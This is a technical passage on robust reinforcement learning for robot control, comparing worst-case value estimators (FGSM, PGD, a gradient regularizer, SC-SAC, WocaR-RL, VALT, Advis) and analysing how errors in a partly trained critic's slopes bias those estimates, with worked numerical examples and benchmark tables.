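A single step with η = ε is FGSM. Chen and colleagues take ten steps of ε/10, which requires ten backward passes. With these settings no coordinate can move further than ε, so step 4 never changes anything, and a coordinate reaches the edge of the box only if its slope keeps the same sign at every step. PGD moves downhill from s, so it can stop in a local minimum when a deeper one lies elsewhere in the box.

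One-variable examples show how the estimates differ. All of them use ε = 0.1, and PGD takes ten steps of 0.01.

| Value function and state | Regularizer | FGSM | PGD | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(s) = −s² at s = 1 | −1.20 | −1.21 | −1.21 | −1.21 |
| V(s) = s² at s = 0.05 | −0.0075 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |
| V(s) = −s² at s = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |

In the first row, the value at s = 1 is −1 and the slope is −2, so the regularizer gives −1 − 0.1 × 2 = −1.20. The function gets steeper beyond s = 1, which the linear approximation does not account for. FGSM and PGD both move to s = 1.1 and get the exact worst-case value.

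In the second row, the state is near the minimum of s². The regularizer returns a negative value, although s² is never negative. FGSM steps past the minimum to −0.05, where the value is the same as at the start. PGD reaches the minimum.

In the third row, the state is at the top of a hill, like the upright posture of the balancing robot. The slope there is zero, so all three methods stay where they are. Starting PGD from a random point in the box avoids the problem.

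The extra computation PGD requires seems to improve results only in some conditions. Chen and colleagues trained controllers for Cartpole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, with four random seeds. They tested the controllers in 121 simulators with the mass and friction scaled by factors from 0.2 to 1.8. With ε = 0.003, controllers trained with PGD earned more reward than those trained with the regularizer at the three lowest masses, and about the same at the others.

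They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in limited steps using newly collected experience. In their version, the worst-case estimate affects the advantage, a measure of how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. The actor learns from these advantages, while the critic still learns from ordinary returns. In the robust Bellman backup, by contrast, the worst-case value becomes part of the critic's target.

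### One update of SC-SAC

State-Conservative Soft Actor-Critic (SC-SAC), the algorithm that Kuang and colleagues built around the regularizer, uses the estimate to update both the critics and the policy. It modifies soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored past transitions and rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, written Q_min below, because a single critic tends to overestimate. It also keeps a slowly changing copy of each critic to compute targets.

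The robot first takes an action in the nominal simulator, and the program stores the transition (s, a, r, s′). The program then draws 256 transitions from the store and performs these updates:

1. **Critic.** For each transition, the policy samples an action a′ for the next state s′. The target is y = r + γ[Q_min(s′, a′) − ε Σ |∂Q_min/∂s′ᵢ| − α log π(a′ | s′)], using the slowly changing copies. Both critics move towards y.
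2. **Actor.** The policy samples an action a for the stored state s. The actor's weights change to increase Q_min(s, a) − ε Σ |∂Q_min/∂sᵢ| − α log π(a | s), using the current critics.
3. **Randomness.** The program adjusts α, the weight on the randomness bonus, to keep the policy's randomness near a set level.
4. **Target copies.** Each copy moves 0.5% of the way towards its current critic.

The terms with ε are the only difference from ordinary SAC. In the critic's update, they lower the value of reaching a state where a small displacement would greatly reduce the expected return. In the actor's update, they favour actions whose value does not depend sharply on the exact state. Because the action changes with the state, the slopes include the effect of the policy's reaction to the displacement. The paper's update formulas omit the sum of absolute values, but the derivation requires it, since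 a gradient is a vector and cannot be subtracted from a number.

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, the critics' value for the next state is 40, and the absolute slopes add up to 200. With ε = 0.005, the penalty is 0.005 × 200 = 1. If we ignore the randomness bonus, the target is 1 + 0.99 × (40 − 1) = 39.61, compared with 40.6 in ordinary SAC.

Such penalties accumulate because every target includes the penalties on later states. Kuang and colleagues suggest starting the search for ε at a setting where the regularizer's penalty is about 0.5% of the original objective. If a robot earns a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, and loses 0.5% of the next state's value at every step, then V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.995 × V. This gives a long-run value of about 67, a third less than the 100 it would be without the penalty.

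### SC-SAC in simulation

Kuang and colleagues tested SC-SAC in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics benchmarks. The tasks were Hopper, HalfCheetah, the two-legged Walker2d and a double pendulum balanced on a cart. They trained with five random seeds, for 200,000 steps on the pendulum and a million on the other tasks. They set ε to 0.005 throughout, a value they had chosen by a search on Hopper alone. Because they rescaled each coordinate by its standard deviation in earlier training data, this allows a displacement of half a percent of one standard deviation.

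The tests varied the simulated robot's mass or friction, which had stayed fixed during training. Each measurement averaged 160 episodes, with eight for each of four late-training policies from every seed. SC-SAC kept more of its return than SAC as the parameters moved away from their nominal values. When the team drew masses and frictions from bell-shaped distributions, SC-SAC's returns clustered more at the high end in the walking and running tasks. On the pendulum, the two algorithms did about equally well because only extreme changes affected either one.

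In the nominal environment, the training curves of SC-SAC and SAC were almost the same, while a competing method, in which a trained adversary sometimes overrides the policy's actions, lost performance in several tasks. SC-SAC may have matched SAC because ε was so small. The match also suggests that SAC's usual solution is one of several with nearly equal nominal return, and that the penalty steers training toward a less fragile one.

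The comparison with domain randomization used two groups of SAC policies, one trained with random masses and the other with random frictions. Both groups performed well when the parameter randomized in their training changed, but poorly when the other one did. SC-SAC was trained with both parameters fixed and held up under changes in either.

This supports the claim that a nearby-state penalty can protect against errors nobody thought to simulate. It does not show that SC-SAC is better than domain randomization in general, because the experiment did not test randomizing both parameters, as an engineer who doubted both would do.

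Removing the penalty from either the actor's update or the critic's made the policies less robust. Kuang and colleagues also tried five values of ε. Results changed little between 0.001 and 0.005, but at 0.01, double the chosen setting, the policies did worse even in the nominal environment, so there is little room to increase ε. The regularizer added about 32% to training time. On Hopper, for example, a thousand training steps took 22.8 seconds instead of 17.3.

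To check the linear approximation, Kuang and colleagues picked a random state and two perpendicular directions, and plotted how SAC's value estimate changed around that state. Over small distances, the plot was close to a flat plane. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one state and a two-dimensional slice of a much larger box, and neither direction was chosen for being harmful. The plot also used a trained policy and its critic, so it doesn't show that the approximation works early in training, when the critic's slopes may be badly wrong.

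### Bounding the effect of a false reading

With sensor error, the worst-case estimate is the minimum of Q(s, π(s̃)) over the permitted false readings s̃. The same gradient methods can search for this minimum if they differentiate through the policy and hold the true state s fixed. Another approach is to find which actions the false readings could cause and then search among those actions.

WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), takes this second approach. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each component of the action by passing ranges of possible readings through the policy network layer by layer. If a reading of 1.0 may be wrong by 0.1, the calculation starts with the range 0.9 to 1.1 and finds the range of every unit that depends on it, through to the outputs.

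These limits always contain every action the false readings can cause, but they may also contain others. Suppose one unit computes 2x, another computes x, and the output is the first minus twice the second. The output is zero for every x. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the range calculation gives 1.8 to 2.2 for both the first unit and twice the second. It treats these two quantities as unrelated, so it allows outputs from −0.4 to 0.4.

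WocaR-RL then trains a second critic for the worst case, alongside the ordinary one. Its target is

r + γ · min over â of Q_worst(s′, â)

where â ranges over the actions within the computed limits. For continuous actions the minimization takes 50 gradient steps. It is a search in the space of actions, which has 8 dimensions for Ant, instead of the 111 dimensions of its readings. Liang and colleagues prove that the exact version of this backup is a contraction and converges to the policy's true worst-case value under sensor error. With the wider limits, it converges to a lower bound on that value. The guarantee doesn't fully carry over to the neural version, since 50 gradient steps may miss the lowest action and the second critic has errors of its own.

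The actor learns to choose actions that both critics rate highly. Another term discourages the policy from changing its action when the reading changes slightly, with more weight on states where a bad action would do more harm. In the video game Pong, a state has a high weight when the ball is close to the player's paddle. Making the policy smooth everywhere would not be enough, because even a slightly wrong action can be disastrous on a route that passes right beside a hazard. The second critic steers the policy toward another route.

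In the original tests on Walker2d, WocaR-RL earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than the best earlier method, which trained an adversary alongside the agent. WocaR-RL used about half as many training samples and half the time. In the Atari game BankHeist, Liang and colleagues report a score of 754 under that attack, compared with 508 for the best competitor and 102 for an unprotected agent. The second critic's estimates rose and fell with the actual reward under attack on Walker2d and Ant, but reward scaling put the two quantities in different units, so this test could not confirm the size of the estimates.

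Later tests of WocaR-RL were less favourable. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) ran its PPO version against a range of attacks. On Walker2d its lowest score was 3,791, the highest among the five PPO-based methods they tested. On Ant its lowest score was −637, worse than unprotected PPO.

The original program may explain part of this. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the program computed the action limits for sensor errors of 0.01 in every task, while the usual attacks on these tasks use errors of 0.05 to 0.15. They also found that it omitted the weights on important states. The published results may therefore be weak evidence of how well the full method works.

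### A soft worst case in a single critic

Nakanishi and colleagues wanted a method that would work with SAC, which needs far fewer simulator interactions than PPO. They first adapted WocaR-RL to SAC. It learned well at first, but performance collapsed on all four tasks as they increased the permitted sensor error, even when they computed tighter action limits. They attribute the collapse to the actor never having practised with false readings. It therefore never learned to respond to them sensibly, and the worst-case estimates kept falling as the permitted error grew.

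Virtual alternative training (VALT) puts false readings into both the critic's and the actor's updates. It needs only the agent's usual critic because the adversary's objective is the exact opposite of the agent's. The value of a situation to the adversary is therefore the negative of its value to the agent, and a separate critic for the adversary would add no information.

VALT also softens the minimum. Let V(s, s̃) be the expected value when the robot is in state s and the policy acts on the reading s̃. The adversary chooses more harmful readings more often, with probability proportional to exp(−V(s, s̃)/β), instead of always choosing the worst one. Leaving out SAC's randomness bonus, the value that enters the critic's target is

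−β log( average over s̃ of exp(−V(s, s̃)/β) )

where the average covers all permitted readings equally. Suppose there are two permitted readings, one leading to an action worth 10 and the other to an action worth 2. With β = 4 the adversary picks the harmful reading 88% of the time, and the formula gives about 4.3. When β is close to zero the result approaches the strict worst case, 2, and when β is very large it approaches the plain average, 6. Because every reading contributes, a single reading that the critic wrongly rates as terrible has less effect than it would under a strict minimum, especially when β is large. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that this backup is also a contraction.

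They built two versions:

- VALT-SOFT trains a small network to produce false readings with roughly these probabilities. The network learns from stored states and the agent's critic, so it needs no extra time in the simulator. Resetting it every 1,000 or 2,000 steps made training slightly more stable, perhaps because the resets stop it from settling on one kind of error.
- VALT-EPS mixes random readings with the worst reading that PGD can find. It uses two PGD steps from a random start, and the share of worst readings rises from zero to one during training.

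The table gives each method's average score under whichever of eight attacks lowered it most. The attacks range from random noise to attackers trained against that agent. For each method, Nakanishi and colleagues trained eight agents and tested the median one. Robust-SAC adds only a term that keeps the policy's actions similar for similar readings, and VALT uses the same term in every task except Walker2d. SAC-PPO trains the agent against a separate adversary and needs 5 to 10 million extra interactions.

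| Task | SAC | Robust-SAC | SAC-PPO | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −51 | 2,026 | 1,823 | 4,647 | 3,584 |
| Hopper | 2,979 | 2,947 | 3,198 | 3,212 | 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 5,180 | 1,343 | 3,442 | 4,981 |
| Ant | −1,953 | 68 | −354 | 1,487 | 2,757 |

VALT helped most on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Hopper even unprotected SAC was hard to disrupt, and on Walker2d the simple smoothing term did slightly better than VALT. On Ant, PPO with a smoothing term had the highest worst-case score of all the methods Nakanishi and colleagues tested (3,196), although it trained for 10 million steps and VALT for only 3 million. The protection also lowered scores when readings were accurate. On HalfCheetah, SAC then scored 10,985 and VALT-EPS scored 6,027.

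### Reusing trajectories already collected

Andam and colleagues estimate worst-case returns without a worst-case critic. Their method, adversarial importance sampling (Advis), takes the trajectories that PPO has already collected and gives each one a new weight according to how likely its actions would have been under attack:

weight = product over steps of π_wc(a | s) / π(a | s)

Here π is the policy that collected the data, and π_wc approximates how that policy would act on the worst false readings. The weighted average of the observed returns estimates the return under attack.

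To find π_wc, Advis computes limits on the policy's average action, much as WocaR-RL does. If an action turned out better than expected, Advis models the attack as moving the average as far from that action as the limits allow, which makes the action less likely. If the action turned out worse than expected, the modeled attack moves the average as close to it as the limits allow. This is an approximation, because there may be no single false reading that produces all of these shifts.

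The ordinary critic still helps decide whether an action was better or worse than expected, and its estimates affect π_wc only through that yes-or-no decision. The returns being averaged come from actual rewards, so an early error in the critic can put an action in the wrong group without adding a wrong value to the estimated return.

The main difficulty is that the weights multiply over time. If an attack made every action 10% less likely, a trajectory of 100 steps would have a weight of about 0.00003 and would contribute almost nothing. Advis reduces the problem by using short stretches of each trajectory, gradually increasing the permitted error, and rescaling the weights so they add to one.

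Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 trained attackers, where earlier studies had used between about 30 and 200. They did this because the attacker settings that did most damage to one method were often weak against another, so a small selection can make an agent look safer than it is. Advis had the highest worst-case score in all three of their main tasks:

| Task | Advis | Best other method | WocaR-RL |
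|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,111 | 4,028 | −89 |
| Hopper | 1,569 | 1,129 | 596 |
| Walker2d | 2,155 | 1,624 | 185 |

WocaR-RL came last in each task, even though the team's version restored the weights on important states and raised the sensor errors used to set the action limits to match the attacks. On HalfCheetah, with similar batch sizes, Advis took about a third less training time than WocaR-RL. Advis agents gave up some performance when not under attack. On Hopper with accurate readings, Advis scored 2,600, compared with 3,317 for WocaR-RL and 3,555 for the smoothing term alone.

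## How errors in a partly trained critic distort the worst-case estimate

Chen, Liu and Katz hypothesize that worst-case training is most vulnerable before the critic converges. Their hypothesis concerns errors in the critic's gradient as well as in its values. In later work on PPO, Chen and colleagues also attribute the problem to the gradients, and add that PGD does not help when the gradients are highly inaccurate.

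Early errors in the critic can ruin the final policy only if they distort the worst-case estimate, bootstrapping then carries the distortion into later targets, and the resulting policy collects data too poor to correct it.

### Accurate values with wrong slopes

Ordinary training moves a critic's values towards targets but doesn't constrain its slopes. *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024) illustrates this with two curves fitted to the same sample points of a known function. Both pass through every point, but their slopes there can differ from each other and from the true slope. Collecting more transitions doesn't remove the problem, because infinitely many curves fit any finite set of points.

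Suppose the true value of a state s is −s² and the critic has learned −s² + 0.05 sin(40s). The critic's error is at most 0.05, but the sine term changes the critic's slope by up to 0.05 × 40 = 2 in either direction. The table shows the worst-case estimates for ε = 0.1 at two states, with PGD taking ten steps of 0.01.

| State | True worst case | Regularizer | FGSM | PGD | Critic's exact minimum |
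|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.9425 | −1.09 | −0.90 | −0.67 | −0.89 | −1.12 |
| s = 1.021 | −1.26 | −1.45 | −1.22 | −1.22 | −1.22 |

The ripple is zero at both states, so the critic's values there are correct and only its slopes are wrong. At s = 0.9425 the true slope is −1.88 but the critic's is +0.12, so the regularizer subtracts almost nothing. FGSM steps the wrong way, to 0.8425, and returns a "worst-case" value higher than the undisturbed value. PGD steps down to 0.9325, where the slope has the opposite sign, then steps back, and alternates between these two points until it runs out of steps.

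At s = 1.021, less than 0.08 away, the critic's slope is −4.04 instead of −2.04, which makes the regularizer's worst-case estimate too pessimistic by 0.19. FGSM avoids most of this error because it steps in the right direction and then uses the critic's value at the edge of the box, which is off by only 0.04.

A much smaller ripple can have the same effect. *ABI* (2026) gives a general version of the example for slopes with respect to actions. If the true value is −a, the true slope is −1 everywhere. Adding 0.01 sin(201a) changes the value by at most 0.01 but makes the slope at a = 0 about +1. A ripple of any size can reverse the slope if its frequency is high enough.

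Ruling this out requires a limit on how quickly the slope of the error changes. Suppose the error varies by at most Δ within a neighbourhood, and its slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. For one variable, the slope error at the centre is then at most √(ΔL), as long as the neighbourhood extends at least √(Δ/L) to each side. In the table's example, Δ is 0.1 and L is 80, so the bound is 2.8, while the largest slope error is 2. Because of the square root, making the values a hundred times more accurate lowers the bound on the slope error only tenfold.

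Ordinary actor-critic methods have a related problem, since many actors learn from the critic's slopes with respect to the action. According to *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020), the bias in such an actor's update depends on the error in those slopes, so a critic that fits its targets closely can still give the actor poor updates. But in SAC and similar methods, the critic's targets contain only values. The regularizer adds slopes to the targets, so a slope error can affect every later value estimate.

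*First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning* (Schramm, Perrin-Gilbert and Carpentier, 2025) measures both kinds of error in a problem with one state coordinate and one action, which is small enough to solve exactly. A three-layer network trained on values alone had a root-mean-square error of 0.21 for values and 0.66 for slopes with respect to the action. Training the network to match the slopes of its targets as well reduced these errors to 0.11 and 0.15. The experiment used ordinary Q-learning without an adversary, and the regularizer uses slopes with respect to the state, not the action. Still, this seems to be the nearest available measurement of the error that Chen, Liu and Katz describe.

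The measurement also suggests that slope errors can have little effect in a small problem. With one coordinate and ε = 0.1, a slope error of 0.66 changes the regularizer by 0.07, which is a third of the typical value error.

### Slope errors over many coordinates

Robots have many more coordinates, and the regularizer adds up the absolute slopes of all of them. Suppose a coordinate has no effect on the true value, but the critic's slope along it is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The slope is correct on average, but its absolute value is always 1, so the regularizer always subtracts ε for it. If the true slope were 5, the same errors would give 4 or 6, and the average penalty would be correct. The false penalty therefore comes mainly from coordinates that barely affect the true value, and it always makes the estimate more pessimistic.

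If the slope errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and all the true slopes are zero, the false penalty averages about 0.8εσ per coordinate. With σ = 0.66 and ε = 0.005, the total is 0.03 for Hopper's 11 coordinates and 0.29 for the 111 coordinates of Ant in MuJoCo. The Ant total is larger than the value error of 0.21 that Schramm and colleagues measured. Their slope error may not carry over to Ant, but the calculation shows that a negligible penalty per coordinate can add up to more than the value error across many coordinates.

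FGSM uses only the signs of the slopes, so noise affects it differently. If every true slope has the same size and the critic gets 30% of the signs wrong, the true value at the chosen corner is lower by only 40% of the possible amount. Moving each of 111 coordinates by ε also puts the corner a straight-line distance of about 10.5ε away, which may be well outside the states the critic has trained on.

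### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

Taking the minimum of the critic's estimates biases the worst-case estimate downward, even when the critic's errors are zero on average. Suppose five nearby states are all worth 40, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the five estimates averages 38.84, or 1.16 too low, because it is the one with the most negative error. With ten states the bias is 1.54, and with a hundred it is 2.51. The bias is also proportional to the size of the errors, so it should be largest when the critic is least accurate.

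Ordinary Q-learning has the opposite bias, tending to overestimate values because it takes a maximum over actions. A robust backup contains both a maximum and a minimum, so the two biases partly offset each other but don't necessarily cancel.

The example with five independent errors overstates the problem in a small box. The same network produces all five estimates from nearly identical inputs, so they share most of their error. *CARE-VI* (2026), a method for ordinary reinforcement learning, models critic error as a bias plus random fluctuation, and notes that two separately trained critics can share some of the fluctuation. A single critic's estimates for neighbouring states probably share far more. Shared error moves all five estimates together, so it doesn't change which one is lowest. If 99% of the variance is shared, the bias of the minimum falls from 1.16 to 0.12.

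The remaining bias comes from errors that vary within the box, which over short distances are mostly errors in the critic's slope. The bias in the minimum should therefore be small when the critic is smooth and ε is small, but it can be serious otherwise.

Limited sampling can produce a similar bias even if the critic is perfect. An adversary that chooses between next-state distributions compares the average value under each, and the program can only estimate these averages from samples. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) lists the finite number of sampled next states among the sources of bias in its critic's targets. Suppose two distributions both have an average next value of 10, and individual values have a standard deviation of 4. With four samples from each, the lower of the two estimates is 8.87 on average, and with a hundred from each,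 it is 9.77. The state-conservative target largely avoids this bias because it searches around each simulated next state separately.

### How bootstrapping accumulates a bias

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and every worst-case estimate of a next state's value is wrong by an extra amount b. The first target is then wrong by 0.99b. Once the critic has learned that target, the next one includes both the old error and a new b, so it is wrong by 0.99 × (0.99b + b), or about 1.97b. The error keeps growing towards γb/(1 − γ) = 99b. If a robot receives a reward of 1 per step and the maximum value of a state is 100, underestimating each next state by an extra 0.5 eventually lowers the critic's values by about 50.

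The backup is still a contraction in this example. It shrinks the old error at each sweep, but each sweep also adds a new one.

*Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods in the Uncertain Volatility Model* (2026) describes a similar build-up of errors in finance. Its critic is trained on values, which doesn't guarantee that its slopes are accurate. A later calculation uses the critic's slope at every time step, so the slope errors add up along the path.

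A constant b is an extreme case. In the sine example, the regularizer was 0.19 too high at one state and 0.19 too low at another nearby, so a robot that passed through both would accumulate much less error. False slopes in unimportant coordinates and minima over noisy values are more harmful because they push the estimate down almost everywhere.

If episodes never ended, a constant bias of 99b would leave the policy unchanged, since it would lower the value of every action equally. But suppose an episode ends when the robot falls, and the robot earns 1 per step until then and nothing afterwards. The bias lowers the value of staying upright, while the value of having fallen stays at zero. If the estimate is more than about 1.01 too low per step, the critic gives staying upright a negative value, and the actor learns to fall immediately.

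In Chen and colleagues' version of PPO, the bias enters only the advantages. PPO computes these by summing the critic's one-step errors, with weights that shrink faster than they would under the discount factor alone. At common settings (a discount of 0.99 and an additional factor of 0.95), a constant bias b in each one-step error shifts the advantage by about 17b, so the bias accumulates less but still considerably.

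*Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) bounds the loss that critic errors can cause. If the critic is within e of the best achievable worst-case values everywhere, and the policy always takes the action with the highest estimate, the policy's worst-case value is at most 2e/(1 − γ) below the best possible. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.1, the bound is 20. Errors rarely combine in the most damaging way, so the loss should usually be smaller. Early in training, e may be 10 or more. The bound then guarantees nothing for the robot that earns 1 per step, because it exceeds any return the robot could get.

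When a network replaces the table, errors can also grow without limit. Wang and Zou call robust learning "off-transition-kernel" because the values refer to the worst-case dynamics while the samples come from the nominal simulator, and they warn that it can be unstable or diverge when a function approximates the values. For example, suppose a network with a single weight w estimates the value of state A as w and that of the next state, B, as 2w. If all rewards are zero, the correct weight is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, training on A alone replaces w with 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, so the error nearly doubles at each update. Training on B as well could hold the error down, but in robust training B may be a perturbed state that the simulator never produces, in which case the critic never trains on it. Wang and Zou designed a learning rule for linear functions that provably converges, but the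 methods that use gradient-based estimates with neural networks have no such guarantee.

When learning is stable, accumulated errors fade once their source disappears. Suppose the critic improves until b is zero, after the error has reached 99 times its original size. About 460 more sweeps bring the error below the original value of b. In SC-SAC, the slowly changing critic copies need about 200 updates to cover most of the distance to the current critics. If we count 200 updates as one sweep, 460 sweeps take roughly 90,000 updates, out of a million in a typical run. By this rough estimate, errors from the start of training should be gone long before the end. They can harm the final policy only if they change something that later training fails to reverse, such as the data.

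### When the policy stops collecting useful data

Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies*, ran an experiment that separates the effect of the adversary from the effect of the data. Their algorithm, robust fitted value iteration, repeatedly computes worst-case targets and fits a network to them. They tested it on swinging up and balancing a simple pendulum, a pole on a cart, and a Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a rotating arm. The adversary disturbs the state, the action, the observation and the physical parameters, and it computes these disturbances from the gradient of the learned value function.

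Lutter and colleagues trained one version on states from across the whole possible range and the other on states from the policy's own attempts. They also ran both versions without an adversary.

| | States from the whole range | States the policy visited |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | Learned all three tasks | Learned all three tasks |
| Adversary | Learned all three tasks | Failed on the cart and the Furuta pendulum |

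The adversary had the same limits in both versions. With states from the whole range, a stronger adversary slowed learning and slightly lowered the reward, but the policy still completed the tasks at every strength tested. With states from the policy's own attempts, the reward on the cart rose at first and then dropped when the adversary was strong. On the Furuta pendulum, which is more sensitive because its parts are small and light, the reward never rose under the stronger adversaries.

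The failed policies often ended up doing nothing. Lutter and colleagues explain that the policy never discovered a sequence of actions that works despite the adversary. As far as it had learned, every attempt would fail, and attempts reduced the reward because the task penalizes large actions. Doing nothing was therefore the best option it had found, and doing nothing produced no data from which it could learn otherwise.

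This supports part of the early-error hypothesis. The value network started with random weights in every run, and the resulting errors did no lasting harm when the data covered all the states. A walking robot's state has too many coordinates to sample fully, so its training resembles the runs in the column where the adversary won.

But the experiment doesn't show that critic errors caused the failure. If the adversary could defeat every swing-up the policy was able to attempt, an accurate critic for that policy would also have favoured doing nothing. Lutter and colleagues attribute the failure to limited exploration.

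In another experiment, Lutter and colleagues calculated targets by simulating several steps ahead before using the network's value. Longer simulations usually sped up learning because the targets depended less on the network. On the cart and the Furuta pendulum, however, very long simulations prevented convergence, even though the simulator was exact. The problem was worse when the data came from the policy's own attempts, and the robust algorithm worked better with slightly shorter simulations than the ordinary algorithm did. The simulated actions follow the gradient of the value function, which is random at first, so Lutter and colleagues suggest that long simulations can reach regions where the network has had no training and lead learning to a poor solution. This explanation was made after the fact, but it connects a random early value function with lasting failure.

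An adversary that seeks high costs also tends to end episodes early, before it has explored much, and so trains poorly. Hwang and Hong (2023) point out this problem in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, where they train an adversary to find the worst next state. They move the adversary to the main agent's current state before every step, so that it learns about all the states the main agent reaches, including those it would never reach by itself.

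### How much an exact search would help

Some of the error comes from approximating the minimum rather than from the critic. If the critic is within D of the true value at every state in the box, its exact minimum over the box is within D of the true minimum, regardless of the slopes or the number of coordinates. At the state that is truly worst, the critic's value is at most D too high, so its minimum is at most D above the true minimum. Where the critic is lowest, the true value is at least the true minimum and the critic is at most D below that value, so its minimum is also at most D too low.

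In the sine example, the exact minima of −1.12 and −1.22 are both within 0.05 of the true worst cases. The regularizer's errors of 0.19 therefore come mostly from assuming that the slope at one point holds across the whole box.

Unlike the regularizer, FGSM and PGD have only half of this guarantee. Their estimates can't be more than D below the true minimum, but they can be far above it. At s = 0.9425, for example, FGSM's estimate was 0.41 too high.

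D is the largest error anywhere in the box, including corners where the critic may have no training data, so it can be much larger than the critic's average error on states the robot has visited. A better search is then more likely to find a state whose value the critic greatly underestimates, and to put that estimate into the training signal.

### Ant without a smoothed critic

If the linear approximation caused most of the damage, replacing the regularizer with PGD should help. Chen and colleagues compared the two on Ant in the Isaac Gym simulator, without constraining the critic's slopes. Ordinary PPO had a return of 6,340 in the nominal environment. The table shows the nominal returns of the two worst-case methods, averaged over four random seeds.

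| ε | PPO with the regularizer | PPO with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,554 | 6,347 |
| 0.003 | 5,700 | 5,998 |
| 0.005 | 6,112 | 5,696 |
| 0.007 | 1,667 | 469 |
| 0.01 | 174 | 181 |

At ε = 0.007 both methods collapsed, and PGD did worse (469 against 1,667). With only four seeds, one successful run could account for much of that gap, so PGD may not really be worse, but it didn't prevent the collapse. Chen, Liu and Katz had also found that FGSM with an unsmoothed critic sometimes failed to beat the regularizer.

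On Cartpole, by contrast, the regularizer's nominal return fell to 418 at ε = 0.01, while PGD scored 496, close to ordinary PPO's 498. Cartpole has only four basic state variables, the positions and speeds of the cart and the pole. The critic may be accurate throughout a box with so few dimensions, in which case a closer search would find a real minimum. On Ant, a closer search may find the critic's errors instead. This would explain both results, although two tasks are not much evidence.

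A simpler explanation is that a large ε makes the policy too cautious, as Kuang and colleagues warn. Perhaps no gait can withstand a shift of 0.007 in every coordinate at every step. If so, a policy trained with a perfect critic would also perform badly, and early errors would not be the cause.

The sudden drop between ε = 0.005 and ε = 0.007 fits either explanation. In the example of the falling robot, a small increase in the penalty made it best to give up, and this could happen whether the penalty was accurate or came from critic errors. Training with the same PGD search and a smoothed critic gave a return of 6,942 at ε = 0.007, so that radius doesn't have to ruin the nominal return. But smoothing reduces the critic's true slopes along with the false ones, so it also makes the objective less cautious.

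The results at smaller radii are harder to explain by caution alone, because a cautious policy should give up some nominal return but do better when conditions change. Chen and colleagues grouped their altered simulators by how far mass and friction were from nominal, and recorded each method's lowest average return in each group. On Ant, neither unsmoothed method beat ordinary PPO in any altered group at any ε. In the group furthest from nominal, the regularizer with ε = 0.005 scored 3,545, compared with 4,005 for ordinary PPO. So the worst-case methods often gave up nominal return without gaining protection. This suggests that their estimates were poor, although it could also mean that small shifts in the state model changes in mass and friction badly.

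Measuring the worst case directly would help separate these explanations. A researcher could run a finished policy in the simulator, move the robot by up to ε after each step in the most harmful way a search can find, and compare the measured return with the critic's worst-case estimate. If the measured return were much higher than the estimate even after an extensive search, the critic would probably be too pessimistic. If the return and the estimate were both low, the disturbances would be too strong for that policy.

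### Evidence about timing

The claim that the damage happens early in training is an inference from final results. Chen, Liu and Katz evaluated policies from the last 30,000 of a million training steps, and Chen and colleagues tested robustness after training had finished. The later paper includes reward curves for the whole of training, but a low reward can come from a bad critic, a bad policy or an impossible task. It also estimates how steep some critics are on a simulated quadruped after training, but steepness is not the same as error, since an accurate critic should be steep where the robot is about to fall. Neither paper tracks the error of the critic's gradient during training.

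The critic's false slopes may do the most harm in the middle of training rather than at the start. A network with small random weights usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so its slopes may be too gentle at first. The regularizer would then subtract too little, and the estimate would be too optimistic. False slopes may appear later, as the network fits noisy targets from a policy that keeps changing. If so, delaying the adversary for a short time would not avoid the worst period.

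Schramm and colleagues trained SAC on a version of Ant whose simulator can calculate how the next state and the reward change with the current state and action. This let them train one set of critics on slopes as well as values. Agents with these critics learned faster and more smoothly at first, and their value estimates for 1,000 held-out states settled sooner, but their final returns were about the same as for ordinary SAC. This is some evidence that more accurate slopes help mainly early in training, as the hypothesis predicts, although the experiment did not include an adversary.

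## Smoothing the critic to steady the estimate

If false slopes in the critic distort the worst-case estimate, one remedy is to penalize steep slopes during training, so that the critic gives nearby states similar values. Chen, Liu and Katz proposed this in 2024 in an algorithm called ELVEn-SAC. Chen and colleagues followed in 2026 with PPO-PGDLC, which adds a smoothed critic to the PGD search. Both algorithms keep the adversary and change how the critic learns.

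### What the penalty does to a critic

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which its output can change as its input moves. Lipschitz regularization holds this rate down by adding a term for steepness to the training loss. In PPO-PGDLC the critic minimizes, averaged over the states the robot visits,

½(V(s) − R)² + λ(Σ |gᵢ|)²

where R is the target return, gᵢ is the critic's slope along coordinate i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term pulls the critic towards its targets and the second flattens it.

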